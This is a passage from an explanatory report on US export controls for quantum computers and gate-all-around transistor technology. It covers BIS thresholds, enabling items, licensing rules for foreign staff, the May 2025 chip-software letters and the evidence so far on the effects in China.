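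The error limit rises with the number of qubits because a larger machine has more to spare for correcting errors or reducing their effects, so it can tolerate less accurate gates. BIS wrote that the tolerable error levels off at about 1 percent once a machine has around 2,000 qubits.

That explanation doesn't quite match the last row, which covers a machine with 2,000 qubits even if its gates fail one time in ten. If a machine of that size can tolerate an error of about 1 percent, one would expect the limit to be 1 percent. BIS may have thought that anyone who can connect and control 2,000 qubits has already solved the hard engineering problems, but it didn't give this as a reason.

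The table also leaves out speed. Gates on superconducting machines typically take well under a microsecond, while those on trapped-atom machines can take hundreds of times longer. Two machines with the same size and error therefore get the same treatment even if one needs an hour for a job the other finishes in a minute.

### Which qubits count

The entry counts only physical qubits that are "fully controlled", "connected" and "working", and BIS defines each term. A company therefore can't classify its machine by the qubit count in its press release.

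- **Fully controlled** means that an operator can calibrate the qubit, set its starting state, apply gates to it and read out the result.
- **Connected** means that the machine can perform a two-qubit operation between any pair of working qubits. The two don't have to be neighbors. On many chips each qubit touches only three or four others, and the machine passes a qubit's state along a chain until it reaches the right place.
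- **Working** means that the qubit can take part in general quantum computation at the accuracy in the system's specifications. A dead qubit on a chip doesn't count.

These conditions exclude some large experiments. In September 2025, physicists at the California Institute of Technology reported using 6,100 trapped atoms as qubits, three times the number in the last row. But they had not yet performed two-qubit gates across the array, so its qubits were not "connected" and the array was not a controlled quantum computer.

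The entry counts physical qubits, even if the machine combines them into logical qubits. If a company turns 1,000 physical qubits into 20 reliable logical qubits, the machine still falls in the row for 700 to 1,099 physical qubits. A limit based on logical qubits would be hard to apply consistently, because companies use different error-correcting codes and can choose between more logical qubits and better ones.

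BIS also included a note to the entry explaining that a quantum computer can meet the description even if it holds no permanent qubits. In a photonic quantum computer, for example, the qubits are particles of light that the machine creates during a calculation and then discards.

The whole entry excludes annealing machines, which are designed to settle into the lowest-energy state of a physical system and read the answer to a problem from it. D-Wave, the best-known maker, sells annealers with more than 4,000 qubits. BIS gave no reason for the exclusion, but the most likely one is that annealers are built for a narrower set of problems, mainly optimization, and can't run the known quantum algorithm for breaking common encryption.

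### The table and some real machines

The makers' published figures can be roughly compared with the table, but they are only a guide to the legal classification because companies don't all measure errors the same way.

| Machine | Announced | Qubits | Two-qubit error | Limit at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Willow | December 2024 | 105 | 0.33% | 0.1% |
| Zuchongzhi 3.0, from the University of Science and Technology of China | December 2024 | 105 | 0.38% | 0.1% |
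| IBM's Heron, third version | 2025 | 156 | Above 0.1% for most pairs | 0.1% |
| Quantinuum's Helios | November 2025 | 98 | 0.08% | 0.01% |

None of the four seems to meet the limits for control. Willow's gate error would have to fall by more than two thirds to meet them. But a 500-qubit Google machine with gates no better than Willow's would need a license, because the error limit at that size is 0.4 percent.

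Google also reported an error of 0.14 percent on a second Willow chip, but for a different type of two-qubit gate. The entry requires the C-NOT error, which would be roughly double because a C-NOT generally takes two of those gates. The published figure therefore looks closer to the limit than the relevant error would be.

IBM's chip was closer. The company said that 57 of the chip's 176 connected qubit pairs made fewer than one error in 1,000 operations. The other 119 had higher error rates, so the average was probably still above 0.1 percent, though perhaps not by much.

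Helios had the most accurate gates of the four, and its error was well below the limit for a machine with 100 qubits. But it has 98 qubits, and the limit for that size is ten times stricter. Two more qubits of the same quality would have made it a controlled computer. The limit loosens tenfold at 100 qubits, but at most twofold at each later step until it disappears at 2,000.

In October 2025 the American company IonQ reported an error rate of 0.01 percent in a prototype and planned to use the method in a 256-qubit machine in 2026. Exporting a machine of that size requires a license if its error rate is 0.2 percent or lower, so the planned machine would be covered even if its error rate were 20 times the prototype's.

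BIS said it was aiming at "a near-term generation" of machines, and the limits were indeed just beyond what companies were announcing when the rule appeared. BIS therefore acted shortly before most of the controlled machines existed. The Zuchongzhi figures show that a Chinese laboratory had built a machine close to Willow's level by then, so American controls could at most keep later advances from China.

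### Parts of a quantum computer

The rest of 4A906 covers components. Paragraph b covers qubit chips and circuits, including traps for charged atoms and the links that carry quantum states between chips. Paragraph c covers the devices that calibrate, set, manipulate and measure qubits. Both apply only to items "specially designed" for a computer that meets the limits in the table, so a control unit for a computer that doesn't meet them is normally not covered.

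Two further entries cover software (4D906) and know-how (4E906) for developing or producing the components. Neither separately lists know-how for a complete computer. This may not matter much in practice, since most of what a company knows about building its machine concerns the qubits and the equipment that controls them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also controlled six kinds of enabling items, each with its own technical limits. Temperatures are in kelvin (K), a scale that starts at absolute zero (−273.15 °C).

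| Item | Entry | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cryogenic control chips | 3A901.a | CMOS chips designed to work at 4.5 K or below |
| Parametric amplifiers | 3A901.b | Designed to work below 1 K at frequencies from 2 to 15 GHz, with a noise figure below 0.015 decibels |
| Complete cooling systems | 3A904.a | At least 600 microwatts of cooling power at or below 0.1 K for more than 48 hours |
| Pulse tube coolers | 3A904.b | Able to stay below 4 K, with at least 1.5 watts of cooling power at 4.2 K or below |
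| Cryogenic wafer probers | 3B904 | Able to test devices at 4.5 K or below, on wafers at least 100 mm wide |
| Purified silicon and germanium | 3C907 to 3C909 | Less than 0.08 percent of the unwanted isotopes |

The first item is control chips that work at around 4 K. They use a redesigned form of CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, and can sit inside the refrigerator that cools the qubits. Superconducting qubits have to be at about 0.02 K, but ordinary control chips don't work below about −40 °C and would also warm the qubits. Engineers therefore keep ordinary chips some distance away and run several cables to the qubits. With thousands of qubits, there would be too many cables and the signals would take too long. BIS controlled the redesigned chips because it thought larger machines would need them.

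Parametric amplifiers boost the signal used to read a qubit. This signal is so weak that noise from a normal amplifier would drown it out. Parametric amplifiers work at very low temperatures and add almost no noise.

### Refrigerators, probers and isotopes

The limit on complete cooling systems was a compromise. BIS reviewed the systems already on sale and found that basic research laboratories tended to buy the weakest, while developers of larger quantum computers tended to buy the strongest. It chose a limit meant to cover the second group's systems, but acknowledged that the distinction "is not clear-cut". A physicist looking for dark matter may also need a powerful refrigerator, and the entry has no exemption for that use.

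EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies* gives the cooling limit as 600 microwatts. Text copied from the official PDF can show 600 milliwatts instead, because the Greek letter for "micro" turns into an m. An exporter who relied on that figure, which is a thousand times too high, would conclude that no ordinary laboratory refrigerator was controlled.

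Cryogenic wafer probers save time by testing many devices on a whole wafer while it stays cold. Without one, a developer who wants to know whether a new qubit design works has to cool the device, test it, warm it up and start again with the next one. BIS thought the probers gave developers a distinct advantage, because slow testing had held back work at low temperatures.

The controls on silicon and germanium apply to purified materials for qubits that store information in the spin of an electron. Natural silicon contains about 4.7 percent silicon-29, whose nucleus also has a spin and acts like a tiny magnet that disturbs the qubit. Germanium-73 causes the same problem in germanium. The three entries cover the purified materials as thin layers on a wafer, as gases and other compounds for growing those layers, and in bulk.

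This is the best designed of the six limits. Sellers already supply a certificate of isotopic composition, so a customs officer can compare one number on it with the limit. The limit is also almost 60 times below the natural level of silicon-29, so nobody will ship controlled silicon by accident.

The limits for these items are separate from the table for complete computers. An American company doesn't need a license under 4A906.a to sell a 60-qubit machine with an error of 0.1 percent, but it may need a license to send the customer a spare refrigerator.

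The rules restrict both quantum computers and the technologies needed to develop them. The legal scholars Peter Davis, Timo Minssen and Mateo Aboy argue that this goes beyond traditional export controls, according to The Regulatory Review's *Quantum Technology and Export Controls*, but the Commerce Control List has always had separate groups for production equipment, materials and know-how. BIS's firm restrictions on inputs are more unusual because few finished products would need a license. These restrictions make sense if the aim is to slow the next generation of machines, since a foreign laboratory needs the inputs years before it has a computer that meets the table's thresholds.

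The burden falls on suppliers that sell mostly to laboratories, for whom a slow license can be almost as bad as a refusal. QuIC, the European quantum industry association, has asked for faster licensing under the similar EU controls and for simpler exports to South Korea. *Quantum Export Controls* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that QuIC gave no data on how long licenses take, so it is hard to say how serious the delays are.

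### The compromise on foreign staff

Quantum companies in the United States employ many foreign physicists, so BIS had to decide how strictly to apply the deemed-export rule to them.

BIS found that there was a worldwide shortage of quantum experts and that more than half of the quantum-related degrees from American universities went to temporary residents. It also found that ideas moved quickly between academic laboratories, companies and government laboratories in different countries, and that companies that could use new ideas first had a large advantage. Some experts were already choosing jobs abroad, partly because they weren't sure they could stay in the United States. BIS concluded that requiring licenses for staff from countries such as China, Russia and Iran would be "devastating" to future progress in the field.

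BIS therefore removed almost all of the licensing burden, but in three separate steps:

1. Staff from most countries don't need a license at all. The requirement covers only people whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in a D:1 or D:5 country.
2. Employees and contractors who already had access to the know-how on September 6, 2024, can keep it. This includes later versions of the same technology.
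3. A general license covers other people from D:1 and D:5 countries, including new employees. It does not cover anyone on a restricted-party list, such as the Entity List.

An employer or university that uses the general license must report to BIS by February 1 each year. It must state who received controlled know-how or software under the license in the previous year, what each person received and what kind of product it was for. It must also give the same personal details as in an application for an individual license. The first reports were due on November 5, 2024, 60 days after the rule was published.

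When such a person leaves, the employer or university has 30 days to report it. If it knows, it must also tell BIS whether the person is going to work in a D:1 or D:5 country or is moving to another employer or university in the United States. BIS can use the reports to identify a person whose access concerns it and require a license for that person. Failing to report or filing a false report violates the regulations.

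Suppose a quantum start-up in Colorado hires a Canadian physicist and a Chinese physicist in 2026 to work on a controlled amplifier, and neither has a green card. The start-up can show the design to the Canadian without a license or a report. A general license lets it show the design to the Chinese physicist too, but it must include that physicist in its next annual report. If the Chinese physicist later wants to work from Shanghai for a month, the general license would not cover sending the design there. That would be an ordinary export to China, and BIS would presume denial of a license application.

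The exclusion for fundamental research still applies, so a professor who discusses open research with a Chinese student has nothing to report. But a university that accepts a company's secret amplifier design for a joint project must report any student from a D:1 or D:5 country who sees it.

### Does reporting protect anything?

The compromise goes against the best argument for early controls, which is that know-how can't be taken back. A company that can't email a process recipe to Beijing can legally teach it to someone who will later move there. Someone who has spent three years building quantum processors in Colorado can take most of that know-how home, and BIS may not receive the report of their departure until after they have arrived.

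BIS accepted this risk because it thought requiring licenses for foreign experts would be worse. If these experts contribute more to American quantum computing than their home countries gain from those who return, a license requirement would weaken the lead that the controls are supposed to protect. A rejected candidate might also go straight to a foreign competitor. The argument depends on data that BIS didn't publish, especially how many of these experts stay in the United States and what those who leave do afterward. The annual reports may eventually provide some of it.

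The reports may lead a young physicist from China to choose an employer in Canada or Germany to avoid having a personal file with a national security agency. A start-up with ten employees has to track which of them have seen which technology, which is a lot of work if the controlled and uncontrolled parts of a machine are on the same bench. But these burdens are much lighter than applying for a license for every person, and they don't delay anyone's start date.

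BIS had not decided whether to keep the general license, and told commenters it would use their answers when considering future restrictions. It asked how many people would need licenses, what share of the workforce they made up, and whether employers had trained staff to handle the applications. It also asked whether companies would move research or manufacturing elsewhere or change how they hired.

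The Bureau of Industry and Security also asked whether people were developing or using the listed items for purposes other than quantum computing, and whether they intended to publish their research. A license requirement for exporting cryogenic refrigerators, for example, might affect laboratories that have no interest in quantum computers.

### Why 34?

The most public dispute over the controls began in mid-2024, before the American rule existed, when New Scientist found that Britain, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada had all restricted exports of quantum computers using the same limits, starting at 34 qubits, and that none had explained the number. The British government cited national security and refused to elaborate, according to *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations* in Tom's Hardware. *Multiple governments around the world have secretly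 agreed to restrict the export* reports that a French embassy spokesperson would say only that the limits came from several years of multilateral negotiations.

The limits on quantum computers puzzled scientists. The machines of the time were much too small and unreliable to break encryption, the danger people usually associate with them. According to DFN's *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024), a post from a laboratory of Germany's national research network, the limits had no valid official justification and also covered machines too weak for practical use. Christopher Monroe, a co-founder of IonQ, said, "I have no idea who determined the logic behind these numbers."

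Monroe guessed that the number had something to do with simulation, according to the New Scientist article *Multiple nations enact mysterious export controls on quantum computers*. An ordinary computer can simulate a small quantum computer, but each additional qubit doubles the memory it needs. A full simulation of 34 qubits must store 2^34 numbers, about 17 billion. At 16 bytes each, they take up 275 gigabytes, which fits in one large server.

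The guess is plausible if officials were thinking of a single machine. It also fits the strict error limit in the first row, since errors tend to make a quantum computer easier to simulate. It is less plausible if they meant the limit of what any computer could simulate, because researchers had already simulated 45 qubits on a supercomputer in 2017, and a rule based on that limit would have started well above 34.

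BIS explained its reasoning further about five weeks after the German post. It determined that a near-term generation of computers would have at least 34 qubits at the listed error rates, and that this represented "a high level of technological sophistication". This explains why BIS wanted to control machines of roughly that kind, but not why the table starts at 34 rather than 30 or 40. BIS didn't mention simulation.

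The number may be what several governments could agree on. A US entry for quantum computers had been under discussion since at least 2021, and Lawfare reported that coordination problems between agencies and worries about acting alone had delayed it. BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024), described "broad technical agreement" among partners on the controls. A negotiated number can be reasonable without a clear scientific basis, but if this one was negotiated, officials could have explained that.

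The criticism that the machines were useless is weaker. BIS was concerned with the engineering that lets a company go from dozens of qubits to thousands, and never argued that a 34-qubit computer was dangerous by itself. The German post itself suggested that governments might fear what current hardware could make possible later. In 2025 Craig Gidney, a Google researcher, estimated that breaking a widely used form of encryption would take just under a million physical qubits with an error rate of 0.1 percent, and controls imposed only after such a machine existed would come too late.

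However, almost any good quantum computer is a step toward a better one, so the same argument would support a limit of 20 qubits or 200. To choose between them, officials would have to show at what size the engineering becomes hard for a foreign laboratory to reproduce. BIS published no such analysis, so outsiders can't judge whether the table's limits are right or predict how they will change.

The 34-qubit figure also got more attention than it deserved. Tom's Hardware described the rules as covering machines with more than 34 qubits and an error above a certain threshold, which has the error test backwards. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits needs a license only if its gates fail no more than once in 10,000 times. Even Helios, which had some of the best gates of 2025, had gates that failed about eight times as often. Starting the table at 40 qubits would have made no difference to any of the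 four machines above. The limits at 100 qubits and beyond affect far more of the machines companies are trying to build, but hardly anyone asked where those limits came from.

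## What do the gate-all-around transistor controls cover, and were they early?

The controls cover some software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors (GAAFETs), the know-how for making them, and two kinds of etching tool. They don't cover a chip merely because it contains such transistors. Samsung was already making GAAFET chips when the first of these controls took effect in October 2022. The control on manufacturing know-how followed in September 2024, more than a year before Samsung's two main rivals reached volume production.

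### Flat, fin and all-around

A transistor is a switch. Current flows through a strip of silicon called the channel, and the voltage on an electrode called the gate turns the current on or off. In a planar transistor, the standard design for decades, the channel lies flat in the chip's surface and the gate sits on top of it. As manufacturers shortened the channel, current began to leak through the silicon farthest from the gate even when the switch was off.

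The fin transistor, or FinFET, reduces leakage by shaping the channel into a narrow ridge, with the gate covering its top and both sides. Intel sold the first processors of this kind in 2012. In a GAAFET, the channel is usually a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) calls the gate-all-around design key to chips of the 3-nanometer generation and beyond. The bureau expected the design to make chips faster, more energy-efficient and more resistant to radiation, which would be useful in military satellites.

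The hard part is getting gate material between the sheets. In outline, a factory does it in four steps:

1. It grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium on a wafer.
2. It etches straight down through the layers, leaving narrow ridges.
3. It etches sideways into each ridge to remove the silicon-germanium, so that the silicon sheets hang in the air, held at their ends.
4. It coats the sheets with an insulator and fills the gaps with the gate metal.

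In the third step, the etching gas has to remove one material and leave its neighbor almost untouched. Suppose the sheets are 30 nanometers wide and 5 thick, so the gas must etch 15 nanometers inward from each side. If it etches silicon-germanium 100 times as fast as silicon, it removes at most about 0.15 nanometers of silicon, less than the width of an atom. If the ratio is only 10 to 1, it could remove 1.5 nanometers from both the top and the bottom of a sheet, more than half its thickness.

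### The design software

Wassenaar's members agreed in December 2021 to control software for designing GAAFET chips. BIS published the American version on August 15, 2022.

A chip designer starts with a description of how signals should move through the circuit and ends with a layout file of the shapes the factory has to print. Software does most of the translation. Export control entry 3D006 covers software "specially designed" for developing GAAFET chips if it is also specially designed to do this translation or to optimize the chip's power use or timing. Exporters need a license to send this software to China but not to most American allies.

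The control's weak point is the phrase "specially designed". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged that design programs differ by capability rather than by transistor type, and that outsiders may struggle to tell whether a program meets the test. A vendor can sell one program that handles both FinFETs and GAAFETs. To work out what the control should cover, BIS asked the public which features are particularly suited to GAAFETs, even though Wassenaar had already settled the wording. BIS also delayed the control until October 14, 2022, on the advice of its technical committees.

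By then, designers had also used some of this software successfully for the first GAAFET test chip, according to BIS.

### The recipe and the drawing

Entry 3E905, from September 2024, covers the know-how "required" to develop or produce chips with GAAFETs. This know-how includes process recipes, which are the conditions and settings for a manufacturing step. For the sideways etch, a recipe might specify the gas mixture, pressure, temperature and time.

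The Bureau of Industry and Security limited the entry to what happens in a wafer plant, so several related things are outside it:

- the layout file, the design software and other know-how used to produce the layout
- the design kit in which a factory gives its customers the rules for their layouts, unless the kit contains functions for certain listed chips
- know-how for checking that a tool works properly or for maintaining it
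- vertical GAAFETs, such as those in 3D NAND, the memory in phones and solid-state drives

The last exclusion was necessary because each memory cell in 3D NAND has a gate around a vertical channel. Samsung had mass-produced it since 2013, and without the exclusion BIS would have put a worldwide license requirement on the know-how for an everyday product. But BIS excluded vertical designs in general and gave 3D NAND only as an example. On a plain reading, the entry doesn't cover the know-how for making the experimental vertical processor transistor that IBM and Samsung presented in December 2021. If so, BIS controlled the design already in production and left out a possible successor still in the laboratory.

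Unlike the entry for quantum computers, 3E905 has no numerical threshold. It applies to any transistor in which a common gate surrounds all the channels, so BIS doesn't have to raise a limit every few years as the technology improves. But the entry has no expiry date, so once GAAFETs become ordinary, as FinFETs did, it will also cover the know-how for slow, cheap chips.

BIS also did not define "wafer production facility", as the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) pointed out. The association, whose members account for more than 99 percent of the American industry's revenue, asked for a definition with a minimum number of wafers over a given period. That would help a university that uses a company's secret recipe to make perhaps only a few dozen experimental wafers a year in a small cleanroom.

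### Tools for etching down and sideways

The same rule requires a license to export two kinds of etching tool that use gas or plasma to any country. One etches in all directions and removes silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. The other etches straight down and is covered only if it has a pulsed power source, a gas valve that switches in less than 300 milliseconds and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements.

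The first tool is nearly specific to GAAFETs, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted that manufacturers also use the second tool's downward etching to make taller and straighter fins. BIS was therefore controlling equipment also used to make FinFETs, which had already been on sale for twelve years.

Neither control was new for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) had, from November 17, 2023, expanded the license requirements for chipmaking tools bound for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. The 2024 rule extended the requirement for the two etching tools to all other destinations. It did not extend the requirement for tools that etch with liquid chemicals, even those that reach the same ratio of 100 to 1, presumably because the bureau thought manufacturers needed dry etching for the sideways step.

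In the mid-2010s, SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment makers, petitioned BIS to review an older restriction on downward plasma etching tools. SEMI supplied evidence that a Chinese manufacturer could make such tools, Silicon Semiconductor reported, and BIS then lifted the restriction. The current entry is narrower, but its value still depends on whether Chinese toolmakers can match the listed features.

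The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to the worldwide license requirement for masks, the patterned plates that chipmakers use to print circuits. The 2024 rule requires a license to export certain masks used with extreme ultraviolet light to any country, while masks for chips on the control list, which are presumably more sensitive, need a license for fewer countries. The association also argued that a worldwide requirement adds paperwork for exports to allies, which BIS presumes it will approve, and that the United States could still control later shipments from those allies to China without it. The law does allow the United States to control those shipments, but without the worldwide requirement partners would have less reason to match the American controls.

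### Who can carry on

GAAFET development was already under way in several countries, with American companies taking part, when BIS wrote the rule. BIS issued a two-part general license so that the rule wouldn't interrupt this work.

Under the first part, a company can send 3E905 know-how to a recipient in an A:5 or A:6 country, such as South Korea or Taiwan, if the know-how supports development or production that had begun by September 6, 2024. The second part lets employees and contractors from D:1 and D:5 countries, such as China, receive the know-how and later versions of it if they were already employed on that date. Neither part applies to anyone on a restricted-party list.

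The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated new hires more strictly for gate-all-around transistor (GAAFET) technology than for quantum computing, where the general license covers them too. A Chinese engineer without a green card who joined an American chipmaker in 2025 needs an individual license before seeing a GAAFET recipe, and BIS presumes denial. BIS justified the GAAFET general license by noting that chip companies already protect their secrets through vetting, access limits and nondisclosure agreements. Those protections are a reason to be lenient, so they don't explain why chipmakers got less freedom than quantum companies. BIS may have thought that a working recipe for a commercial process was worth more to a Chinese competitor than most quantum know-how.

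The rules are most lenient on the know-how for building the etching tools. A toolmaker can show a newly hired Chinese engineer in its American office the design of a controlled machine without a license or a report, but it can't do the same with the GAAFET recipe that runs on the machine.

The Semiconductor Industry Association found that BIS gave two conflicting descriptions of the employees who qualify. BIS's explanation refers to people who already had access to the technology, but the regulation itself mentions only people who were already employed. An engineer who worked on FinFETs in 2024 and moved to GAAFETs in 2026 would qualify under the regulation but not under the explanation. The association also asked whether a company must file a termination report when an employee becomes a permanent resident and no longer needs authorization. BIS has yet to settle either question in a final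 rule.

### A joint project in South Korea

A hypothetical American toolmaker began developing a sideways etching step in 2023 with a South Korean foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. By September 2024, they were exchanging recipes every week.

When the rule takes effect, the toolmaker can keep sending recipes under the general license. It has to report to BIS on the same dates as users of the quantum license, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. Each report describes the technology, names everyone involved in the collaboration and identifies the final product if the company knows it.

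But the general license covers only the know-how. If the foundry orders another controlled etching tool, the toolmaker needs an individual license to ship it, because South Korea was not on the latest public list of partner countries. BIS presumes approval, but the tool can still arrive months after the recipe for using it.

In 2025 the foundry proposes a second, denser GAAFET process. The part of the license for employees expressly covers "future advancements", but the part for foreign partners does not. The toolmaker could argue that the new process continues the work begun in 2023. If it treats the process as a new project, it has to apply for a license. It also needs a license to start work with a different South Korean foundry, however closely it has worked with the first.

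Most of this would hardly matter if the foundry were Japanese. BIS recognized Japan's GAAFET controls eleven days after publishing its own, so the toolmaker could use License Exception IEC for the know-how in old and new projects and wouldn't have to file the annual collaboration reports.

The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to drop the cutoff date for transfers within a corporate family if the company is headquartered in the United States or an A:5 or A:6 country. The request is modest because BIS would probably approve those transfers anyway. The cutoff makes more sense for transfers to a new outside partner, because BIS may want to know who will receive the recipes before the company exports them.

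### The controls and the production calendar

Samsung announced on June 30, 2022, that it had begun initial production of GAAFET chips. Intel and Taiwan's TSMC, the largest foundry, followed with volume production of their own versions in late 2025. The table compares the controls with those dates.

| Control | Date | Relative to Samsung | Relative to TSMC and Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar agreement on design software | December 2021 | Six months before | Nearly four years before |
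| US control on design software | October 2022 | Three and a half months after | Three years before |
| Expanded tool controls for China | November 2023 | Over 16 months after | Two years before |
| Manufacturing know-how, and etching tools worldwide | September 2024 | 26 months after | More than a year before |

Only the agreement on design software came before anyone made GAAFET chips commercially, and the United States had not put it into effect when Samsung started making them. Even that agreement came after companies had begun using the software, because designers finish their work well before a factory starts production.

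The control on manufacturing know-how clearly came after commercialization, but it was still early in a more limited sense. Samsung's first GAAFET chips went into cryptocurrency mining machines, a small market compared with the phones and data centers that TSMC supplies, and in September 2024 only a few companies in the world knew how to make such transistors in quantity. Know-how is easier to protect when fewer companies have it, so for that purpose the number of companies may matter more than the date of the first sale.

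This also makes the GAAFET control fit the 1976 Bucy report better than most of what BIS has done under Section 1758. The GAAFET recipe and the sideways-etching tool are good examples of the manufacturing instructions and "keystone" equipment that the report recommended protecting.

But the 2024 rule added less protection against China than the dates suggest. In October 2022, BIS had restricted the supply of American items, including know-how, to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. It counted any logic chip with non-planar transistors, including FinFETs and GAAFETs, as advanced. An American company that wanted to send a GAAFET recipe to such a factory in 2023 already needed a license. 3E905 mainly added controls on sharing the technology with new foreign employees in the United States and on transferring it through third countries.

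### Forty days of software licenses

The GAAFET software control covers a small part of the market for chip design software. In May 2025, BIS briefly restricted nearly all sales of such software to China. It notified the three leading suppliers, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, by letter that they needed licenses to sell it to Chinese customers.

BIS calls these "is informed" letters. A letter binds only the company that receives it, but violating it has the same consequences as violating any other license requirement. BIS can send one without publishing a rule or asking for comments. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) called this use of the letters novel because BIS had traditionally used them to name particular buyers, and now it treated all of China as an unacceptable risk.

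Cadence's letter was dated May 23, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). Synopsys (2025) received its letter on May 29 and learned on July 2 that BIS had withdrawn it. For Cadence and Siemens, the restrictions lasted about 40 days.

The reversal was part of a trade deal in which Washington and Beijing each agreed to ease some restrictions on important technologies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025). *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025), by the consultancy Trivium China, attributes the original ban to China's slow approval of rare earth exports, which American officials thought broke the spirit of an earlier truce.

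The older GAAFET control seems to have survived the deal. Tony Hemmelgarn, the head of Siemens's software business, announced that the company had resumed sales and restored full access to products under 3D991 and 3E991, which cover less sensitive software and know-how (*A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*, 2025). He did not mention 3D006 software, for which BIS had required a license since 2022, long before the letters.

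The letters avoided the main problem with 3D006, because nobody had to decide whether a program was specially designed for GAAFETs. They also covered a lot of software for ordinary chips. That breadth made them useful in a negotiation, but BIS withdrew them within six weeks. The narrower control may now be harder to defend to allies as a security measure, since they have seen the United States trade away a restriction on closely related products.

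### The November 2026 rule

The latest chip rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which took effect on November 19, 2026, appears to leave the GAAFET controls unchanged. BIS's summary of the rule mentions no GAAFET item, and the rule did not amend Part 736, which contains the GAAFET general license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) also lists no GAAFET item among the main changes.

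The rule can still affect foundries that make GAAFET chips. BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips are restricted AI processors for data centers unless the foundry or the company that packages the chip can show otherwise. The presumption covers chips with any kind of non-planar transistor, including GAAFETs. The new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the chip's designer is not on BIS's approved or authorized lists, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. A foundry could therefore need a license to deliver a finished GAAFET chip for reasons unrelated to 3E905.

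## What have the quantum and gate-all-around controls achieved so far?

The quantum controls have made some equipment harder for Chinese laboratories to buy, but the evidence doesn't show whether or how much they have slowed Chinese quantum computing. Chinese companies now make some of the controlled items, and several started before the American rule appeared. The controls have also burdened sellers and researchers in the United States and allied countries, though the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. The effects of the GAAFET controls are even harder to isolate, because older and broader rules already restricted many of the same exports to China.

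### What else changed

The controls' effect on China can't be properly tested, because that would require a second China with the same scientists, money and ambitions but no controls. The only available comparison is between China before and after September 2024, and other things besides the quantum rule changed around then.

The most important of the others was the Entity List. A listed organization can't import nearly anything of American origin without a license, and BIS usually refuses one, as Elias Huber explains in RUSI's *Export Controls Accelerate China’s Quantum Supply Chain*, a commentary from June 2025. PostQuantum's *China’s Quantum Supply Chain*, a long post on an individual author's blog, describes three main rounds of quantum listings:

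- In November 2021, BIS listed three organizations, including the equipment maker QuantumCTek and the Hefei National Laboratory.
- In May 2024, it listed 22 more, among them the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), which built the Zuchongzhi machines, and Origin Quantum, a company that grew out of the university.
- In March 2025, it moved on to the supply chain and listed seven organizations, including two cryogenics companies and some distributors of scientific equipment.

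So when the item controls arrived in September 2024, most of China's leading quantum laboratories already needed a license for any American refrigerator, however low its cooling power. The new rule changed little about American exports to them. It mattered more for Chinese buyers that weren't on BIS's Entity List, and for equipment from partner countries. Finland's own controls cover a Finnish company's sale of a Finnish product, but the Entity List generally doesn't unless the product has enough American content for US law to apply.

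Chinese funding is the other big complication. China has funded quantum research since 2001, and Anhui province launched a $1.4 billion quantum fund in 2017, a year before BIS named quantum technology as a candidate for control. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in its review *Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement* that a new national venture fund will approach 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion), with quantum technology among its priorities and at least 70 percent reserved for young companies. Private investors have followed. In the Chinese newspaper article *资本赋能 技术突围*, 郑 and 程 (2026) report that Origin Quantum raised nearly 3 billion yuan in June 2026 and that a wave of quantum companies is preparing to go public after regulators made listing easier.

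The US Treasury has prohibited Americans from investing in Chinese quantum computer development since January 2025. A Chinese start-up that grew quickly in 2025 may have gained from state money and from customers who could no longer buy abroad, while losing potential American investors. Its growth rate alone isn't enough to separate these effects.

### Refrigerators from Europe

The clearest evidence that the controls have denied China technology concerns dilution refrigerators, which cool superconducting qubits by mixing two forms of helium. China depended on foreign ones. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in early 2024 that all the refrigerators used for Zuchongzhi came from Finland. Origin Quantum had used German equipment to build its computer, according to MERICS (2024), a German research institute that studies China.

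Allied governments were refusing exports well before the 2024 rules. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chairman, Trevelyan (2021), then Britain's trade secretary, confirmed that in 2020 the government had refused Oxford Instruments, a leading refrigerator maker, licenses to export to China. Trevelyan cited risks to national security and the risk of diversion to weapons programs, but didn't name the products.

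At least one British refusal may only have moved a sale from one ally to another. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) summarizes an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank. After Britain refused an export by Oxford Instruments, the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences reportedly got refrigerators from Finland's Bluefors instead, before Finnish controls were fully in place. The common EU list now makes such a shift less likely.

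In March 2026 a senior Chinese scientist said that restrictions had affected access to key equipment and had spurred domestic breakthroughs, according to MLex's *China highlights quantum-hardware breakthrough after export restrictions* (2026). Part of the problem is older and not specific to quantum computing. An earlier study found that Chinese laboratories were having increasing trouble buying research tools of all kinds, according to South China Morning Post's *Scientists in China ‘struggle to get instruments because of US export controls’*. The study counted nearly 1,900 scientific instruments among the more than 4,500 items on the US control list.

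These accounts make it very likely that some laboratories had to wait, pay more or settle for something else. But they don't include the length of the wait or any experiment that a laboratory postponed, so they aren't enough to show that the controls delayed capability.

### Chinese machines before and after 2024

CSIS's review gives the sizes of several Chinese machines.

| Machine | Year | Type | Qubits |
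|---|---|---|---|
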